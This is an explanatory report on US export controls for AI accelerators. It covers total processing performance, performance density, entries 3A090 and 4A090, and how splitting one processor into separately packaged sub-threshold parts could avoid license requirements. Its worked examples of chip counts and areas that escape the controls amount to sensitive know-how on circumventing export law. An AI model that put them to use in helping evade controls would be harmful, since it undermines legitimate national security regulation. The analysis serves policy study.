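# Splitting AI Accelerators to Stay Under Per-Chip Limits

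## Dies, packages, boards and the limits placed on them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells to data centers. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export accelerators above a certain performance to China and, later, to dozens of other countries. The rules set this limit per chip, so a designer can try to stay under it by splitting one powerful processor into several weaker units, each below the threshold, which the buyer then links to work on one task. Whether this succeeds depends on the counted unit, the object whose performance a rule compares with its threshold. "Chip" is too vague a term for this object because engineers and salespeople use it for things of very different sizes.

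### From die to data center

The smallest unit is the die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer and carrying a complete circuit. Factories print the circuit with light, and the printing machine's optics limit the area it can expose at once. Engineers call a die that fills this area "reticle-sized". Nvidia's Rubin GPU, scheduled for the second half of 2026, contains two such dies.

The GPU is a package, the sealed unit that holds one or more dies and sits on a board. People who buy a "chip" are usually buying a package. Besides the two large dies, a Rubin package holds 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* puts the package at 336 billion transistors, with another 2.5 trillion in the memory.

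Packages go onto boards. Nvidia's current board is the Vera Rubin Superchip, which, despite its name, carries three large packages: one general-purpose Vera processor and two Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* says that such products look more like a motherboard than a chip. Boards go into a node, which is one server. The Rubin node is a liquid-cooled compute tray. For the older H100 GPU, Nvidia sells a server with eight accelerators.

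A rack holds many nodes. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, equivalent to 36 Superchips. Nvidia groups 40 racks of five types into the Vera Rubin POD, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes as a single supercomputer. A data center can house several such groups, and an operator can network several data centers to share one workload.

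Data generally moves more slowly the further up these levels it travels. In the larger version of the H100, according to the NVIDIA datasheet, the processor reads the memory in its own package at 3,350 gigabytes per second. It exchanges data with neighboring GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and at 128 gigabytes per second over standard PCIe. Where a designer splits a processor therefore greatly affects how well the pieces work together.

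Nvidia itself has switched between counting packages and counting dies. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference pages on data-center hardware, records that Nvidia announced the Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, though it had named the previous generation's rack NVL72 by counting packages. Both racks have 72 packages with two dies in each. At a trade show in January 2026, Nvidia went back to calling the Rubin rack NVL72. A rule that allowed a buyer 100 "GPUs" would have permitted the rack as the NVL72 but not as the NVL144.

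### Total processing performance

The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules (BIS for short), defined it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The designer calculates this for each processing unit on the integrated circuit, the legal term for a chip, and adds up the results. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and running an AI model consists largely of repeating this step. By convention, the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, hence the factor of 2, so the figure on a datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS already. The bit length is that of the longer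 of the two numbers multiplied.

Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

Nvidia's H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the main US control begins. Its datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that is with "sparsity", a mode in which the hardware skips part of the work because some of the numbers are zero. BIS counts only the "dense" rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives the TPP. The 16-bit figures give the same result. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card that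 draws about half the power and has a lower TPP.

| Version of the H100 | Bit length | Datasheet rate, with sparsity (trillions per second) | Dense rate | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module (SXM), up to 700 watts | 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Module (SXM), up to 700 watts | 16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| Card (PCIe), 300–350 watts | 8 | 3,026 | 1,513 | 12,104 |
| Card (PCIe), 300–350 watts | 16 | 1,513 | 756.5 | 12,104 |

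A chip's TPP depends on which part is measured and at what stage of manufacture. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, points out that a bare die may score higher than the finished chip, because manufacturers often disable part of the circuit during testing and packaging. According to Lockwood's figures, the full design of the H100's die has 144 blocks of computing circuitry, and the module as sold uses 132. At the same clock speed, the complete die would have a TPP of about 17,300. In a package with several dies, however, each die scores lower than the whole package.

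TPP is also limited to peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out the speed of the memory and of the links to other chips, so two products with the same TPP can perform quite differently in use.

### Why a limit per unit invites splitting

Suppose that a rule requires a license for any unit with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and looks at nothing else. A company has a processor that scores exactly 4,800. It redesigns the product as four units of 1,200 each and sells them separately. No unit comes anywhere near the limit, yet a buyer who links all four has the same peak arithmetic as before:

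4 × 1,200 = 4,800

Splitting a processor works because the total TPP stays the same while the limit applies to each piece separately. If a processor has performance P and the limit is L, dividing it into more than P/L equal units puts each unit under the limit. An H100, with a TPP of 15,832, would need to be split into four units of 3,958 each.

Lowering the limit postpones the problem. If the regulator cuts it from 4,800 to 1,200, the company can respond with five units of 960. Each cut makes splitting more awkward, because more pieces need more links, but it also covers products that nobody meant to control. CSET thinks US officials faced this difficulty in 2023, when they probably wanted to reduce the threshold to 1,600. That limit on its own would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips.

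A buyer can get a similar result without a redesign by ordering many of the smaller data-center chips already on sale, which together equal the restricted ones. BIS added performance density, the ratio of TPP to die area, as a second test in 2023 to prevent this "workaround."

The sum in the toy case is a best case for the company, because four linked units will rarely match one undivided processor. How much performance they lose depends on the links and the task. But AI work is easier to divide than most computing. Customers who train large models have spread single jobs over many accelerators for years, and Nvidia designed the 72 GPUs of its rack to work together, so buyers of split units would be extending an existing practice.

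Current US law is also stricter than the toy rule. According to CSET, exporters must calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board. Four units of 1,200 on one board would therefore count as 4,800 and need a license. To benefit from the split, the company would have to ship them on separate boards.

### Splitting and ordinary chiplet design

Many processors consist of several dies for reasons unrelated to regulation. A chiplet is a die designed to be combined with others in one package. Smaller dies reduce manufacturing costs because each defect on the wafer ruins less silicon. Once a die has reached the largest size that the lithography machine can print, adding a second die is the obvious way to put more circuitry in a package. Nvidia, for example, joins two full-sized dies to make Rubin more powerful and sells the pair as one GPU.

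An ordinary chiplet designer joins the dies before the sale so that the finished product scores higher, while a designer who splits an accelerator to meet a limit keeps the counted units separate until after the sale so that each scores lower.

A budget product and half of a split accelerator can have the same silicon and the same datasheet. Suppose a company makes a die with a TPP of 2,400 and sells a two-die package in one market and a single-die package in another. Under a TPP limit of 4,800 with no other conditions, only the two-die package needs a license. The single-die package could be a budget model for customers with modest needs, or it could be half of an accelerator, to be combined with the other half later.

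A lower score by itself is therefore weak evidence of avoidance. The card version of the H100 has about three quarters of the module's TPP, and its much smaller power budget is a plain reason for the difference. The evidence would be stronger if the weaker product appeared soon after a new rule and scored just below the threshold, or if it had links far faster than a unit of its size could use alone.

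US law considers a chip's purpose on one point. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 escape the main entry for advanced chips, 3A090, if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. CSET expects officials to judge this from features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and from publicity material. The exporter calculates TPP itself by adding up the processing units, whatever the reason for having several.

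### The US rules in order

BIS has set the limits in a series of rules since 2022. The first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is dated October 7, 2022. The advanced computing rule, which contains the definition of TPP given above, followed in October 2023. BIS issued two more rules in January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is for chip factories and packaging companies. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on January 15, 2026. The latest rule, on remote access to data centers, took effect on November 19, 2026 and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

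### Why the counted unit matters between states

A single government can change its export rule when chip designers find a way around it. BIS issued the 2023 rule as an "interim final" rule, which let the agency set an effective date while still taking public comments. States in a treaty limiting their computing power would normally need each other's consent to change a definition, so a poor choice of unit could last much longer.

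They would also be applying one definition to different kinds of hardware. Two states could each have 16 million TPP of total computing power, the first in 1,000 packages of 16,000 TPP and the second, which cannot make or buy such packages, in 16,000 packages of 1,000 TPP. A limit of 4,800 TPP per package would cover all of the first state's packages and none of the second's. This could happen without the second state splitting anything on purpose, if its industry had built what it could. Export controls may themselves widen such differences between countries' hardware. CSET expected the 2023 rule to leave Chinese companies relying on stockpiled and less advanced chips, and to increase the pressure on them to find domestic replacements.

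Counting dies or boards instead would shift the advantage without removing it, since national industries may also differ in how many dies they put in a package and how many packages they put on a board. Measuring performance would also be difficult. For TPP, BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its published material, which works for a company that advertises its chips. But a government that builds accelerators for its own use has no reason to publish such figures, so the other parties to a treaty would need another way to establish what each unit can do.

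## What US export rules count as one chip

US export rules count all the arithmetic circuitry in one package toward the limit. They do not add up separate packages, even on the same board or server. Dividing a processor into several dies within one package therefore does not lower its total, but dividing it into several packages may avoid the license requirement. This reading depends on two entries in the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods that may need an export license. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers the boards and computers that contain them.

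### Inside the package

Entry 3A090 covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain performance levels. A digital processing unit is a block of circuitry that does calculations, and a large accelerator has many. Under the entry's technical note, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted it in February 2025, the TPPs of all the units are added together.

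The total includes units that do little AI work. A package that holds an accelerator die with a TPP of 4,500 and a general-purpose processor with a TPP of 400 has a total of 4,900, which is over the main limit of 4,800. The entry applies whatever the product is called, and its notes list graphics processors, neural processors, vision processors, memory chips that can compute, and programmable chips that customers configure, among others.

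The formula does not specify what counts as one integrated circuit. Engineers use the term for either a single die or a finished package with several dies, and so does BIS. In 3A090, it refers to both an "integrated circuit die" that is not yet packaged and the "final packaged IC". It calls a package that combines memory with a processor a "co-packaged" integrated circuit, but also calls the processor itself an integrated circuit.

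Several pieces of evidence favor counting the package as one chip. 3A090 refers exporters to a note under an older entry, 3A001.a, for examples of integrated circuits. That note has long included multichip and three-dimensional circuits alongside circuits made from a single piece of silicon. Industry usage is similar. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Integrated Circuits* (2018), a terminology standard for three-dimensional circuits, treats a stack of connected dies as a "multichip IC" and distinguishes it from chips connected on a circuit board.

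BIS's December 2023 *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* defines a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit that contains a well-defined subset of functionality". Designers combine chiplets in a single package on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring beneath the dies. When an exporter asked about measuring die area for performance density, BIS answered that the exporter should count each logic chiplet "within the package" that has three-dimensional transistors.

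A company might try to exploit that definition. If a chiplet is itself an integrated circuit, it could argue, then each chiplet should have its own TPP, and none of them need reach the limit. The arithmetic of performance density shows why this argument is weak. Suppose that a package contains two chiplets, each with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 800 square millimeters. Treating the package as one circuit gives:

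(2,400 + 2,400) ÷ (800 + 800) = 3.0

If the company counted performance for one chiplet but area for the whole package, it would get:

2,400 ÷ (800 + 800) = 1.5

The second figure is half the real density and falls just below 1.6, where BIS's lower tier of controls begins. A ratio of performance to area makes sense only if both numbers describe the same silicon. Since BIS adds up the area of all the logic chiplets in a package, it must add up their performance too. BIS's answer was about area, not TPP, so this is an inference, though a very safe one.

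Separating a processor from its memory would not lower the processor's TPP, because high-bandwidth memory contributes nothing to that score. It would also cost the memory an exemption. BIS exempts memory from paragraph c of 3A090 when it shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing. Without that exemption, high-bandwidth memory requires a license for shipment to China and other arms-embargoed countries if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the package or stack. A stack covering 100 square millimeters would pass that limit at just over 200 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of the speed at which an H100 reads its memory.

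### Boards and computers

Entry 4A090 applies to computers, "electronic assemblies" such as circuit boards with their parts attached, and components. Its two main paragraphs correspond to the higher and lower tiers of 3A090. In its December 2023 answers, BIS described the products covered by 4A090 as "containing integrated circuits, any of which meets or exceeds the limits" for chips. Because of the word "any", the exporter tests each circuit separately. Leaving performance density aside, a board with one package of 4,800 TPP needs a license, while a board with four packages of 4,700 TPP does not, although its total of 18,800 exceeds an H100's.

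The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the single-chip test when it answered public comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter found the limit in 4A090 inconsistent with the limit in 4A003, an older entry for computers that uses a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, and asked which one applied to exports to China. BIS replied, under Topic 19, that 3A090 and 4A090 control items "based on the performance of a single chip", while the 4A003 formula "describes aggregate performance across multiple chips". Officials therefore already had a measure that added up the performance of chips across a whole computer, but they did not use it in the entries for AI accelerators.

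CSET says exporters add up all the packages on a board, which conflicts with this reply. The reply is stronger evidence because BIS wrote the rule and was answering a question about this specific distinction. The formula also adds up the processing units "on the integrated circuit" and has no step for adding up the circuits on a board. CSET's principle works for a package with several dies, but a board with four separate packages of 1,200 TPP each most likely needs no license under 3A090 or 4A090.

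Another commenter objected that 4A090 was too broad because a civilian product could need a license just for containing a single controlled chip. The commenter compared this with the "see through" rule in US arms regulations, under which a controlled part can bring the whole product under control, and asked BIS to exclude computers and boards with one such chip unless someone had installed it to evade the license requirement.

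BIS refused, explaining in its reply under Topic 25 that it needed 4A090 to ensure that putting controlled chips into larger products "is not conducted to circumvent the intent of the 3A090 controls". It also rejected the comparison with arms regulations. In its view, the chip changes the board's technical characteristics, and the board then has its own classification. BIS added that exporters already did something similar for ordinary computers, whose classification requires them to calculate the central processor's performance.

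The concern behind this reply was that companies might hide a powerful chip inside a larger product. A company that splits an accelerator instead builds a powerful product from chips that are each too weak to need a license, and 4A090 does not cover that product.

The entry also covers only general-purpose computers and their parts. BIS classifies network security appliances and DNA sequencing appliances, for example, under other entries, and it does not classify routers or switches as computers. To cover controlled chips in other kinds of equipment, BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries in 2023, including some for encryption products. An exporter first classifies the machine without regard to the chip, then checks whether the chip brings it under one of these paragraphs. The .z paragraphs use the same test as 4A090, which is whether the machine contains a chip that meets the limits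 by itself.

Under the February 2025 control list, a chip that was exempt from 3A090 because it was not meant for data centers did not make a board or computer containing it controlled either. A company could therefore mount eight exempt gaming chips on boards in one server, and the server would not fall under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the classifications for larger products "are based on the incorporation of an integrated circuit" that meets the limits, which again suggests that the limits apply to each chip individually.

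BIS has kept to this approach since. 4A090.b, the lower-tier paragraph of the computer entry, was still an empty placeholder in December 2023, and BIS promised to revise it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists 4A090.b among the items that need a license for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. In June 2026, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) described the products in 4A090.a as "containing" chips that 3A090.a covers.

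### Six hard cases

The table applies these rules to different arrangements of identical circuit blocks, each with a TPP of 3,000. It covers only the main limit of 4,800 and leaves out the rules based on performance density, which would restrict some of the smaller units.

| Hardware | Total TPP | TPP that counts against the limit | Over 4,800? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies in one package | 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Very high |
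| One logic die stacked on another | 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Very high |
| An uncut wafer with 60 blocks | 180,000 | 180,000 | Yes | Very high |
| Two packages on one board | 6,000 | 3,000 each | No | High |
| Eight packages in one server | 24,000 | 3,000 each | No | High |
| A module that the customer plugs into a second module | 6,000 | 3,000 each | No | Moderate |

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two dies in one package, and both contribute to its score. In a less common version of this design, the two dies would have no direct connection and would communicate only through the board. The total would probably still be 6,000, because the formula contains no condition about how the processing units connect. This is somewhat less certain, because the product would be closer to two chips that share a housing, and the company might say that it had sold two circuits in one container.

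**Logic stacked on logic.** Manufacturers can stack one logic die on another and connect them vertically. When an exporter asked whether to count the area of every level or only the largest, BIS replied that for logic on logic "the area of all levels should be counted". It excluded high-bandwidth memory because memory is not logic. Adding the areas makes sense only if BIS regards the stack as one circuit, and the same is true of side-by-side chiplets. BIS also invited companies to submit specific examples, so it may have expected designs that its answer did not settle.

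Most factories cut a wafer into separate dies, but Cerebras, an American chip company, leaves most of the wafer whole and sells it as a single wafer-sized processor. To measure area, BIS counts "the whole nonseparable logic die", and an uncut wafer fits that description. All 60 blocks are on one circuit, so their scores add up to 180,000. If the factory instead cut the same wafer into 60 pieces and packaged each one separately, none would score more than 3,000, though together they would contain the same silicon and do the same total arithmetic.

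BIS's reply under Topic 19 supports counting two packages on one board as separate chips, and CSET's contrary reading is the main reason for any doubt. The seller's name for the product should not matter. Nvidia calls its board with two Rubin packages a "Superchip", but the board is one product containing several chips. It comes under 4A090 because each Rubin package alone is far over the limit.

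The line between a board and a package could become harder to draw. A manufacturer might mount two finished packages on a small shared base, connect them with very dense wiring and seal them under one lid. Customers would buy and replace the result as one part, and it would resemble a multichip circuit much more than a circuit board, so BIS would have good grounds to add the two scores. A designer who wants the packages counted separately therefore has to keep them recognizably separate, which generally means using slower connections between them.

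**Eight packages in one server.** 4A090 uses the same test for computers and electronic assemblies, so the reasoning for the board applies here too. A realistic design would need packages with a TPP below 1,600, because every performance limit in 3A090 starts at that figure or higher. Eight packages of 1,500 TPP each would total 12,000 without any of them falling under 3A090, whatever their density. Eleven would total 16,500, slightly more than the 15,832 of one H100 module. Such a server could still need a license under another entry, such as 4A003, whose limit applies to the whole computer.

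**A module that plugs into another.** Suppose a company sells a module with a fast connector along one edge, and a customer buys two and joins them to use as one accelerator. Each module contains one circuit with a score of 3,000 when exported, so under the wording of 3A090 neither exceeds the limit. BIS's answers about chiplets do not change this, because they concern dies within one package.

Whether BIS counts two modules as one chip could depend on how they are designed and sold. If each module works by itself and customers often buy just one, the company has a good argument that it sells two products. The argument is weaker if one module cannot operate without the other, or if the company ships both together with a part for joining them. BIS might then treat the pair as a single accelerator taken apart for transport. A company planning such a product would therefore have good reason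 to ask BIS for an advisory opinion first. BIS uses its rules for chip factories and packaging companies to address a separate problem, in which a customer buys unpackaged dies and has another company combine them.

### The text after November 2026

The single-chip test very likely survived the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarizes four main changes. The agency created a license requirement for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It also tightened the presumptions that chip factories and packaging companies must overcome, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

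BIS's summary mentions no change to the TPP formula or to how exporters treat several chips on a board. The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains the control list. Morrison Foerster identifies one of the deletions as 4E091, the entry for AI model weights, which does not affect how exporters count chips.

The rule introduced a limit on the combined performance of many chips, but it applies to data centers, not products. The new requirement takes effect when a data center provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to the companies concerned. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers hardware that already comes under 3A090, 4A090 or a related .z paragraph, along with associated software and technology. A shipment made up entirely of servers whose chips each fall below every limit would therefore not need a license under this requirement.

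Another provision aimed at avoidance also has no effect on a server built entirely from uncontrolled chips. US rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but reexporters cannot use that exemption under the new data-center requirement. A controlled American chip therefore remains subject to the requirement after a foreign company builds it into a server. This prevents companies from hiding a controlled chip in a foreign product, much as 4A090 does for boards.

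### What the ban on evasion adds

Section 764.2(h) of the export regulations also bans any transaction or other action taken with intent to evade the rules. This ban probably does not cover every product that a company deliberately designs to score just below a limit, although it could be read that broadly. A company that makes a weaker chip, measures it correctly and describes it truthfully has complied with the limit as BIS wrote it. BIS would also have had less need for the performance-density test if the ban already covered purchases of many smaller chips.

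The ban is more likely to matter when a company disguises a controlled product. Suppose a seller agrees to supply an accelerator with a TPP of 6,000, splits it in two, ships the halves under separate invoices and sends a technician to reassemble them. The buyer has ordered one controlled product, and investigators could use the contract, design files and assembly instructions as evidence that the seller intended to conceal it. They would have much less evidence if the seller offered the halves as independent products in a public catalog and the buyer connected them with standard equipment.

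BIS has more freedom to consider an order's purpose and size when a chip falls under 3A090 but is eligible for the Notified Advanced Computing license exception. This exception can allow a company to ship certain chips, including lower-tier data-center chips, to China without a full license. According to the December 2023 answers, the exporter first notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a license application. The exporter must provide the chip's TPP and performance density, the order's volume and value, and the expected use.

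BIS explained that it could demand a license because of the type of item, the quantity, the buyer or the intended use. Officials can therefore object to an order for 10,000 chips even if they would have accepted an order for ten, which the single-chip test does not let them do. But under this process, exporters must notify BIS only about chips, boards and computers that meet the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. An order for thousands of packages with a TPP of 1,500 requires no such notice, so BIS may never learn of it this way.

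## Performance density, the 2023 measure against splitting

BIS tests each chip separately, so it needed another way to deal with buyers who replace one strong chip with many weak ones. In October 2023 it added a measure that stays the same when a designer cuts a chip into smaller copies:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimeters, includes the logic dies, which do the processing, but not the memory stacks beside them. Density indicates how much arithmetic the chip can do per square millimeter of this silicon. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

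The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the measure after learning that some chips outside the first controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In the same rule, it dropped its 2022 test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

### The thresholds

Entry 3A090 has two tiers. Chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, need a full license, and in 2023 CSET expected officials to refuse most applications for China. Chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, are eligible for the Notified Advanced Computing exception, so the exporter may only have to notify BIS in advance. For a data-center chip, the tier depends on TPP and density together:

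| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to below 3.2 | Density 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside 3A090 | Lower tier | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| 4,800 or more | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |

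Density matters only in the two middle rows. Whatever its density, a chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is 4,800 or more and outside the entry if its TPP is below 1,600.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800, the older limit, and a performance density of 5.92 would have 811 square millimeters of logic, almost the area of the H100's die. BIS may have chosen 5.92 by calculating the density of a full-sized die at the older limit, then applied that density to smaller chips.

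These thresholds have outlasted much of the policy around them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) lists the same ones for the version of 3A090 that BIS published in January 2025. An April 2026 notice in the Federal Register changed only a date in one of the entry's notes, from April 13 to December 31, 2026.

### Why equal splitting leaves density unchanged

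If a designer divides a chip into n equal parts, TPP and area shrink by the same factor:

(TPP ÷ n) ÷ (area ÷ n) = TPP ÷ area

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 on 800 square millimeters has a performance density of 6.0. Half of it has a TPP of 2,400 on 400 square millimeters, and a third has 1,600 on about 267. The density is still 6.0, so the halves and thirds all stay in the upper tier. Without the density test, they would all have fallen below a TPP limit of 4,800 and escaped that tier.

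Dividing the chip unevenly does not help either. The density of the whole is the average of the parts' densities, weighted by area:

density of whole = (area₁ × density₁ + area₂ × density₂) ÷ (area₁ + area₂)

One part must therefore be at least as dense as the whole. Suppose the designer of the 800-square-millimeter chip puts all the arithmetic circuits on one 400-square-millimeter die and the caches and connections on another. The arithmetic die has a density of 12 and the other has a density of zero. If the company sold them in separate packages, the arithmetic die would be a product twice as dense as the original chip.

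In practice, splitting adds area, because each part needs its own connections to memory and to the other parts. If the total area grows by 20 percent, the density of the example chip falls from 6.0 to 5.0, and its halves move from the upper tier to the lower one. The added area can therefore help a designer whose chip is already close to a threshold. The parts of an H100 would together need about 3.3 times the original area to get below 5.92.

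### How exporters measure the area

The definition of applicable die area covers logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors. In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar one, the channel stands up from the surface, usually as a thin fin, so the electrode that switches the current can control the channel from several sides. CSET says non-planar dies are usually made with manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or below.

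The December 2023 answers from BIS settle which parts of a package count:

| Part of the package | Counts toward the area? |
|---|---|
| Logic die with non-planar transistors | Yes, the whole die |
| Static memory (SRAM) on that die, such as caches | Yes |
| Each such logic die in a vertical stack | Yes |
| Chiplet with planar transistors | No |
| High-bandwidth memory stacks | No |

Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, had already given the same answers about caches and memory stacks at a briefing that November, according to CSET.

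A larger area means a lower density, so exporters benefit when BIS counts SRAM and lose when it leaves out memory stacks. Consider a package with a TPP of 2,700. One logic die measures 600 square millimeters, including 200 of SRAM, and a second logic die of 300 square millimeters is stacked on top. Beside them are memory stacks covering 660 square millimeters and a planar chiplet of 250 that handles connections. The applicable area includes only the two logic dies, so it is 600 + 300 = 900 square millimeters and the density is 3.0, which puts the package in the lower tier. If the exporter could count everything, the area would be 1,810 and the density 1.49, and the package would be outside 3A090. Powerful accelerators need a lot of memory anyway, so counting it would have lowered the density of many of them without any change in design.

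Designers often put connection circuits on a cheaper die made with an older manufacturing process, because those circuits gain little from a newer one. If that process is old enough to be planar, the measure leaves out the die's area, so the package's performance density rises even though its performance has not changed.

Some designs fit the definition poorly. BIS's answers cover SRAM on a logic die, but not SRAM on a separate die stacked on the processor. BIS would probably exclude a die of pure SRAM, as it does high-bandwidth memory. For a chip made entirely with planar transistors, the applicable area is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The sensible reading is that such a chip has to meet only the TPP limit of 4,800. BIS said it knew of no single logic die that combined planar and non-planar transistors.

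Density is also harder for an outsider to check than TPP. Manufacturers advertise speed but do not always publish die areas, and CSET could not find the area of some chips it examined. A distributor may not have the area either. BIS told exporters who lack the density figure to authorize the agency to ask the designer, and added that the agency would usually have the figure already.

### Splitting below a TPP of 1,600

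The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, so a designer can avoid it by splitting a chip into parts that are each below 1,600. If the parts are equal, their number must be greater than the original TPP divided by 1,600. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 1,600 is about 9.9, so it would need to be split into at least ten parts.

| Separately packaged parts | TPP of each | Logic area of each (mm²) | Density | Position of each part |
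|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| 4 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| 9 | 1,759 | 90 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | Outside 3A090 |

Each of the ten parts has a performance density more than three times the upper-tier threshold. Their combined nominal TPP equals the H100's, but the buyer would get less performance in use because the links between packages are slower than the wiring on a die.

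The company has to keep the parts in separate packages. If it puts all ten in one, their scores add up to 15,832 again and the package is in the upper tier. Ten packages on one board most likely remain ten chips under BIS's single-chip test. A part outside 3A090 can still need a license, for example because another entry covers it or because the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of companies and organizations subject to special export restrictions.

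BIS needed the TPP floor of 1,600 because small chips can be as dense as large ones. Suppose a company sells a small server card that recognizes objects in video. Its chip has a TPP of 800 and an area of 130 square millimeters, so its density is 6.2, slightly higher than that of the hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,800. Without a floor, the card would need a full license for China even though its TPP is a twentieth of an H100's. A lower floor would catch more split accelerators, but also more products like this card.

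Because the floor is fixed, designers have to cut newer accelerators into more pieces. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 needs four pieces. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Del Sozzo et al. That gives it a TPP of 56,000, so it would need 36 pieces. Each additional piece is another package to buy and connect, so the floor is a greater obstacle to copying the newest accelerators.

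However, the pieces are getting smaller. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose processors contain two dies of about 800 square millimeters each, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025). If the B300's dies are that size, its density is about 35, and a part with a TPP of 1,583 would take up 45 square millimeters. Each part would need so little silicon that a company starting from this design would spend mainly on packaging, memory and links.

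*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the aggregation of weaker chips among the things that export controls assume officials can prevent but give them no means to prevent. This is correct for chips below 1,600 but too pessimistic for chips between 1,600 and 4,800. BIS cannot see how a buyer connects chips in that range, but the density test keeps the denser ones from reaching the buyer without a license or prior notice.

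### Adding area to lower the density

A designer can also keep the chip large and lower its density by adding logic area. For a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density must be below 3.2 to stay outside 3A090. For a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, it must be below 1.6. The area needed is the TPP divided by the density limit:

- A TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 3.2).
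- A TPP of exactly 2,400 needs more than 1,500 (2,400 ÷ 1.6).
- A TPP just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 (4,800 ÷ 1.6).

A reticle-sized die measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. One such die is big enough for a TPP just under 2,400, but a higher TPP requires a package with multiple dies.

| Full-sized logic dies in one package | Total logic area (mm²) | TPP must stay below | TPP per die |
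|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 858 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1,716 | 2,746 | 1,373 |
| 3 | 2,574 | 4,118 | 1,373 |
| 4 | 3,432 | 4,800 | 1,200 |

Adding the second die doubles the silicon but raises the allowed TPP by only about 14 percent, because the density limit halves at a TPP of 2,400. BIS's thresholds therefore favor splitting at this point in the table. A company that wants to sell as much processing performance as possible outside 3A090 would do better to sell the two dies in separate packages, with a combined TPP of almost 4,800.

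The density test still makes it expensive to replace an H100 with larger chips. Four packages with a TPP of 3,958 each need at least twelve times as much logic silicon in total as the H100 itself:

| Packages that together match one H100 | TPP of each | Logic area of each (mm²) | Total logic area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 | 814 |
| 7 | 2,262 | More than 707 | More than 4,947 |
| 4 | 3,958 | More than 2,474 | More than 9,895 |

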